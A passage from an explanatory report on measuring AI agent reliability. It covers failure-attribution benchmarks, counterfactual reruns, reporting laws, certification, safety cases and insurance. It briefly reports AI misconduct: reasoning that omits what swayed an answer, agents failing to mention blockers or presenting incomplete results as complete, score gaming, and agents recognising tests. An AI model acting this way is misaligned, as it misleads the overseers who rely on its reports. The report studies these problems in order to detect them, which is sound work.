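*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for assigning blame in such cases. Its rule attributes a failure to the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success, which here is the booking agent's search. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) instead attributes the failure to the point where a component that still has the job of catching the mistake misses it, which here is the checking agent's review. Both rules are reasonable, but if different companies had supplied the two agents, the choice of rule would decide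 which company looked responsible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accommodates such disagreements by drawing on several perspectives on the same failure.

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, 58 from a hand-built system and 126 from teams that software had assembled. Experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared their own method, EMFA, with earlier ones.

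| Method | Right agent, hand-built | Right step, hand-built | Right agent, software-assembled | Right step, software-assembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Model reads the whole log at once | 48% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Model reads one step at a time | 34% | 7% | 28% | 18% |
| EMFA | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

On the software-assembled teams, the two simple methods were worse than random guessing at finding the faulty step. EMFA does better by working backwards from the wrong answer. It maps which steps used information from which others, then traces where an error entered, spread or got corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then selects up to four suspected errors and asks a model whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. These results are for GPT-4o. Liao and colleagues also tried the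 method with three newer open-weight models, which scored lower on all four measures.

Fuller records also help. Who&When's logs contain each agent's output but not the instructions and messages it received, so Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause of failure in at least 21% of its cases. They collected 220 failures with the missing inputs, tool logs and details of each system's design. An agent that searched these records found the right component 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and design details, its accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. In both tests the agent had the correct answer to the original task, which a real investigator may not have.

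Human experts find the task difficult too. Chen and colleagues' annotators first labelled the decisive steps independently, and their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

#### Long logs and early conclusions

Who&When's runs are short by current standards. Raj and colleagues collected 50 records with a median length of 286,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 out of 1 for identifying the type of failure in these records after one pass. Asking it to reconsider barely changed the score. Telling it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read raised the score to 0.61 after three more rounds. On Who&When, where the logs are short and there was little left to find, the same instructions lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.52 to 0.44.

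Ending the search for a cause too early can put the blame on the wrong party. Some of the 50 runs failed because the test was faulty, like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. Opus 4.8 recognised only 5% of those cases at first, but after one more round of searching it recognised half of them, with no false alarms.

#### High scores can be misleading

*Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failures. Its developers created each one by replaying a successful run up to a certain step and then planting an error, so they know where each error is. However, planted errors can leave clues that natural ones do not.

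Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the logs of one text-game agent revealed where the planted error was, because the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped straight after it. Models trained on these logs found the error at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1 without that training. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. The models had apparently learned to locate the error by finding where the reasoning text ended.

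On another benchmark, a simple classifier that saw only the words in one turn at a time found 50% of the errors overall, the same as GPT-4.1. The classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. A company should therefore test an attribution tool on natural failures, preferably from its own agents, before using it to assign blame.

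### Testing a cause by running the agent again

Someone who only reads a log can mistake a coincidence for a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators should test their explanations by restoring the agent to a point before the failure, changing only the suspected cause in the history it receives, and letting it continue.

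In Alice's case, an investigator could restore the system to just after the ambiguous search, replace the search for "03/12" and its results with a search for "3 December" and its results, and run the rest 20 times. Another 20 runs with the original history would be the control. If 19 of the edited runs and two of the controls produced the right ticket, the ambiguous search would almost certainly be a cause. But changing the checking agent's reply to "wrong date" might also prevent the purchase. These experiments could show that both mistakes contributed, but not which company had the greater duty to avoid them.

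Restoring the earlier state accurately is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run for nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and for 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final scores were the same throughout, so a tester who compared only scores would have missed the problem.

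That experiment used a fixed program instead of an AI model. A model running on its developer's servers may give different answers to identical inputs, in which case investigators need many runs and can only compare success rates. If the developer has retired that version of the model, outsiders cannot run the test at all. Reruns have also helped only modestly so far, raising step accuracy from 30% to 33% in Chen and colleagues' tests.

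### How far can anyone believe an agent's own account?

Many models generate reasoning text before they act. This text can help explain why an agent did something, but experiments show that it can leave out what influenced the answer. Wijk and colleagues relied on such text to work out what OpenAI's agents were trying to achieve at Hugging Face.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and gave explanations that left out the pattern. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

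IMDA's working group cites work on both sides of the debate over how much a model's reasoning text reveals. Barez and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), warn against treating the text as an explanation of how a model reached its answer. METR replied the same year, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, that the text is much more revealing when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps. This is encouraging for investigations of long, complicated plans, but a simple bias or shortcut could still leave no trace in the text.

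Reasoning text is therefore better evidence of what it contains than of what it leaves out. In the midnight break-in, the text included the requirement for Alice's approval, which is good evidence that her instruction had reached the model. If the text had not mentioned approval, an investigator could not conclude that the instruction had been lost. Raj and colleagues note that the full reasoning of many commercial models is hidden, so outside investigators may not be able to see where the real mistake happened.

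An explanation that the agent generates afterwards is even weaker evidence. The model may have the log to work from, but it has no dependable record of the computation that produced the action. In the PocketOS case, the cloud provider's logs were much better evidence of what had happened than the agent's statement that it had "violated every principle" it was given, even though that statement read like a confession.

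Agents' ordinary reports can mislead too, as when Operator gave the wrong price for Geoffrey Fowler's eggs. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that in two of its tests its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

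Such an omission could mislead a manager who reads only the final report. If a file of refunds was missing, an agent might total the sales without it and present the result as complete. The tool log would still contain the failed attempt to open the file. Software can compare each report with the log and flag any error that the report does not mention. In a dispute, an investigator should use the agent's account to decide where to look, but base conclusions on tool calls, outside records and, where possible, reruns.

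### What companies publish, and what they must report

Outsiders usually have much less to work with than a full log. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information about the 30 products in their index up to the end of 2025:

| Finding | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Documented testing by outsiders | 3 |
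| Published results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Safety documentation specific to the agent | 4 |
| Detailed records of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |

The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. A company with a missing entry may still have tested its agent, since the index covers only public information and companies may share results privately with customers. Still, most people affected by these agents cannot check how well the companies tested them. Documentation for the underlying model is only a partial substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

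Some laws require companies to report serious failures to the authorities. The main ones differ in whom they cover and what counts as an incident.

| Rule | Who must report | What and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data | Breaches likely to put people at risk, normally within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most advanced models | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
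| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Serious incidents, generally within 15 days and sooner for the gravest |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The EU's code of practice gives developers of the most advanced models more precise deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The duty for high-risk systems will have little effect on uses such as hiring until the EU's postponed rules apply in December 2027.

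California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. The state keeps incident reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised summaries.

These laws leave out many everyday failures. If an agent deletes a company's sales figures or buys the wrong ticket, the deployer generally has no duty to report it to any authority.

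## How can reliability evidence decide where an agent is used and who pays for its failures?

Because few everyday failures reach an authority, much of the pressure to make agents reliable has to come from the people who deploy, buy, insure or sue over them. A deployer can use test results to keep an agent out of live use until it reaches a minimum score, an auditor to certify it against a standard, an insurer to price its coverage, and a court to judge whether its owner took reasonable care. All four uses depend on measurements that are weakest for rare, expensive failures.

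### Minimum scores before live use

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a trial to live use. They also advise requiring higher reliability from agents with more autonomy. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. When a customer service agent works alone, nobody checks its answer before the customer sees it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working alone.

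Suppose a shop will tolerate 40 uncorrected errors in every 10,000 refunds. An agent working alone needs an error rate of 0.4% or less. If a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, the agent's error rate can be as high as 1%. But if the reviewer gets tired and catches only 20%, the rate can be no higher than 0.5%. The shop therefore has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch as well as how many its agent makes.

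*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, applies similar reasoning to banks. Its lead author, Mike Hsu, used to run the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, and now works with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. In April 2026, US bank regulators left AI agents out of their guidance on managing model risks, so banks have no common standard for testing agents.

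A profile describes one agent as one institution has set it up, because the same product is much riskier with access to live accounts than in a sealed test environment. The draft includes an example for a coding agent:

| Part of the profile | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Plans and carries out multi-step work, but a person approves every merge and deployment |
| Domain | Certain internal software |
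| Actions | May read, test and draft code and propose changes; may not merge, deploy, alter access controls or read secrets |
| Controls | Human approval, minimum permissions, full logging |
| Minimum results | No attempted catastrophic action, no unrecoverable tool failure, and a minimum score for recognising when a task is outside its domain |
| Expiry | After one month, or on any material change to the model, tools or controls |

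The draft calls the minimum results "floors". Testers should set them before the runs begin; otherwise a bank could look at the results and put the pass mark just below them. One failed safety floor blocks the profile, however well the agent does on average. The metrics stay separate, as in Rabanser and colleagues' treatment of safety, so that thousands of correct payments cannot hide an attempt at a forbidden one.

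Profiles have three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor does. A profile's overall level is the lowest level among its parts, so an independent check of the agent's permissions cannot make up for untested human approval.

If the approval logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the bank must classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest, and under Rabanser and colleagues' advice the agent would need higher scores. But autonomy is only part of the risk. According to the draft, a fully autonomous agent that can only read data is less risky, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval.

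The draft does not specify how reliable an agent must be. Its examples refer to a "mandatory threshold" for recognising out-of-domain tasks without giving a number. It also explicitly leaves open which of its measures best predict real incidents, so a bank could strictly enforce a minimum score on a measure that predicts them poorly.

### Is a 1% error rate good enough for refunds?

Whether a person should review an agent's work depends on what its errors cost. In an invented example, a shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month and gets 1% of them wrong. The 100 errors cost the shop an average of $60 each, or $6,000 a month. A person paid $30 an hour could review each request in 90 seconds, which would cost 75 cents per request, or $7,500 a month. If the reviewer caught 60% of the errors, the shop would save $3,600 a month. Even that catch rate is generous, since participants in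 Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught 39% of hidden defects. Review would therefore cost more than it saved, and the shop would be better off accepting the errors.

Now suppose that once in every 200,000 requests, on average, the agent enters an order number as the amount and refunds $400,000 that the shop never recovers. This adds only 0.0005 percentage points to the error rate but $20,000 a month to the expected loss. If reviewers also catch 60% of these errors, review becomes worth paying for. But the shop would do better to spend $500 a month to have its payment software reject any refund larger than the original purchase, which limits the loss from each error to $5,000, the price of its most expensive product.

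| Monthly cost | Cost of safeguard | Ordinary errors | Rare large error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $0 | $6,000 | $20,000 | $26,000 |
| Person reviews every refund | $7,500 | $2,400 | $8,000 | $17,900 |
| Software checks the price | $500 | $6,000 | $250 | $6,750 |
| Both safeguards | $8,000 | $2,400 | $100 | $10,500 |

The shop probably would not know about the large error in advance. A test of 3,000 requests would have about a 1.5% chance of revealing it, but a year of live use would have about a 45% chance of producing it at least once. Without the price check, review is worth its cost if the large error happens more often than about once in 615,000 requests. To show by testing alone that the error is rarer than that, the shop would need about 1.8 million runs with no large error. The shop can justify the price check, however, without knowing how often the error occurs.

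Expected losses also don't account for whether the shop could survive a failure. A large retailer can absorb a $400,000 loss, but a small shop might go bankrupt, so it has a reason to spend more on prevention or insurance than its expected losses alone would justify.

### What does a certificate show?

A customer who cannot test an agent may rely on someone else's tests. The best-known certificate for agents is AIUC-1, from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched publicly with $15 million of funding to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society.

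Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC identifies gaps in the applicant's safeguards and helps fix them. It then tests how the agent responds to hidden malicious instructions, attempts to extract data and similar attacks. An auditor then reviews the evidence. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited as an auditor. He contrasts the scheme with ISO 42001, an international standard that covers how an organisation manages AI but not how any particular agent behaves.

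ElevenLabs, a voice AI company with the certificate, describes four requirements in the reliability section: safeguards against made-up answers, restrictions on unsafe tool calls, and outside testing of each. As described, none sets a success rate or requires an agent to complete the same task repeatedly. A certified refund agent could therefore still make the shop's 100 errors a month.

ElevenLabs was also the first company to get insurance based on the certificate. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If an agent withstood 5,000 independent attacks, a tester could be 95% confident that fewer than about six in 10,000 similar attacks would succeed, though new kinds of attack could succeed much more often.

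The main concern is who runs the scheme. Cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

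AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed, because they also sell the insurance. This gives them a real incentive to certify carefully, which the rating agencies lacked. But the incentive applies only to failures that the insurance pays for, and the certification fees come in long before most claims. An independent body that accredited the auditors would be a stronger safeguard. OpenAI has backed two related California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

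The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, where customers can look it up. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly retest results.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. A safety case must include reasons why meeting a list of requirements would keep the risk acceptable, while a certificate shows only that the agent met them.

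The refund shop could argue that its agent will cost it less than $10,000 in a typical month. It would need to support three claims:

- Ordinary errors cost about $6,000 a month, based on test runs and past refunds.
- No refund can exceed the purchase price, because the payment software rejects it and testers failed to get around the rule.
- Staff will notice if the agent gets worse, because they recheck 300 random refunds a month.

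A critic can then attack each claim, and the third is weak. If the error rate doubled to 2%, ordinary losses would rise to $12,000, but the staff would find on average only six errors in their sample instead of three, a difference they could easily attribute to chance. The shop would have to check more refunds or give up the $10,000 claim.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed structured safety documentation for the company's most advanced training runs, covering technical safeguards, operating procedures and incident investigations. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can emerge as models improve. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for each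 stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. In a safety case, OpenAI would have to argue that such measures are enough.

A safety case for one of OpenAI's models could support a deployer's argument but not replace it, because OpenAI does not know what limits the shop has put on refunds. A company that writes its own safety case also has a reason to overlook the weak points, so the method works best when an independent reviewer checks the case and can stop the deployment.

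### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance can pay for failures that remain after testing, but in 2026 many businesses cannot be sure they are covered. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. Coverage depends on the type of policy.

General liability insurance covers injuries and property damage. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has written three optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, but that nobody yet knew how many would use them. LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*,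 wrote that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. Insurers with approval may not have added an exclusion to their policies, and Insurance Journal's legal expert thought competition might discourage some from doing so.

These exclusions matter little to the refund shop, because a mistaken payment injures nobody and damages no property. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services, is more relevant to the company that supplies the agent. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) says that insurers increasingly reject claims under technology errors and omissions policies when a model promises a refund or price that the contract does not support. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors and omissions policies and for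 policies that protect company directors.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). If an agent causes a conventional incident, such as a data breach, the policy will often pay. Coverage is less clear when an agent does damage using access its owner deliberately gave it, since there may be no attacker and no unauthorised entry.

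Some insurers, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell policies specifically for AI that cover risks such as a model performing below expectations. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy, available from January 2027, for smaller US businesses that use agents. The policy applies when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, produces inaccurate output or escapes its controls. It may cover the cost of investigating the incident, money the business cannot recover, unexpected usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop, and some claims by other people.

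Even so, the shop should read the wording carefully. Cowbell's cover for lost funds refers to manipulation, unapproved actions and failed controls. A $400,000 refund from an agent that had permission to issue refunds of any size might not fall under any of these. Any insurance would be a poor fit for the 100 small errors a month, because the shop can predict them and would pay for them through its premium.

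#### What data do insurers lack?

Insurers find the risks of agents hard to price because they have few past claims to work from. AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal, but they are a poor substitute for claims involving agents because most AI litigation has concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. An insurer also needs to know how many tasks its customers' agents complete, what those agents are allowed to do and how often they fail without leading to a claim.

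Over time, insurers could learn more about agent failures than any single deployer can. One shop would expect its $400,000 error about once every 20 months. An insurer covering 50 similar shops would expect about 30 a year, enough to estimate the rate and see whether shops with a price check have fewer large claims. If they do, the insurer could charge them less. This would work only if the shops kept comparable records and their agents did not change too quickly.

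Pooling does not help much if the agents all fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $400,000 loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $4 million, and will seldom have more than 20. If every firm's agent runs on the same model and one faulty update affects them all, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $400 million in one year. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer could go bankrupt in that year. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for such events, which would leave firms uninsured against some of the largest failures.

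### Test results as evidence of reasonable care

Test results can also affect a negligence case. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. US courts do not apply this comparison as a strict formula, but it shows how measurements could matter.

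Suppose an outside company ran the refund agent and the shop bore the losses. The price check costs $500 a month and prevents an expected $19,750 of losses, so the company would struggle to justify leaving it out. Once the check is in place, reviewing every refund would cost $7,500 and prevent only $3,750 of losses, so the company could argue that skipping the review was reasonable.

A court would have this information only if somebody had collected it. The company could argue that it had never seen the large error and could not have known how often it would occur. That argument would be more convincing if the company had tested the agent properly, with minimum results set in advance. But an obvious precaution that costs very little may be reasonable even when nobody can estimate the risk precisely.

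Good records can also help people who sue the institution. A profile lists unresolved problems, the risks the institution has accepted and the person accountable for the agent. If a bank accepted a known weakness and a customer then lost money because of it, the profile would be strong evidence that the bank foresaw the harm. It would also show if the bank had used the agent for work on which the agent had never been tested. A certificate has limited value as a defence, since following common practice did not protect the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*.

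### Gaming, outdated tests and the cost to small firms

Once a score decides whether a company can sell or use an agent, the company has a reason to raise the score without improving the agent. A refund agent could keep its error rate below 1% by sending every difficult request to a clerk. A separate minimum for the share of requests it completes would expose this, which is another reason to keep the metrics separate. Developers could also train agents on the test questions. For comparisons between banks, the profiles draft proposes hidden scenarios that change regularly, but it leaves open how to keep tests trustworthy when agents can recognise them.

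Hidden tests in a shared environment produce scores that are easier to compare, but the tests are less like live use. Tests in a bank's own environment are more realistic, but nobody can fairly compare the results with another bank's. The draft therefore reports the two kinds of result separately and requires a statement of how each test differed from real conditions. Monitoring can detect some of the remaining differences, but it may be slow, as the shop's monthly sample shows. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could use good scores to justify releasing agents too early, and they regard reliability tests as a complement to human oversight and monitoring.

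Results also go out of date. AIUC retests agents every quarter between annual audits, but a model developer can release an update the day after a test. The profiles draft is stricter. In one example, as soon as the supplier releases a new model version, a bank suspends the agent's profile until the agent passes again. This is safer but could be expensive, and the draft does not yet specify which changes need a full retest and which need only a partial one.

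Testing costs also favour large firms. A $60,000 assessment adds 50 cents to each request for a shop with 120,000 requests a year, but only half a cent for a retailer with 12 million. Large banks can save more by building many agents on one platform. BNY, a large US bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform. Under the draft, an independent assessor could verify such a platform once, and each agent on it could then have a cheap Level 1 profile. But if the platform's safeguards proved faulty, all those profiles would become invalid at once.

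Smaller firms could share the cost of common benchmarks, or limit what their agents can do so that there is less to test. An agent that can only refund the purchase price to the original card needs far fewer tests than one that can send any amount to any account. A shop using the narrower agent would need a clerk to handle some customers' problems, but it could check the agent's limits in an afternoon.
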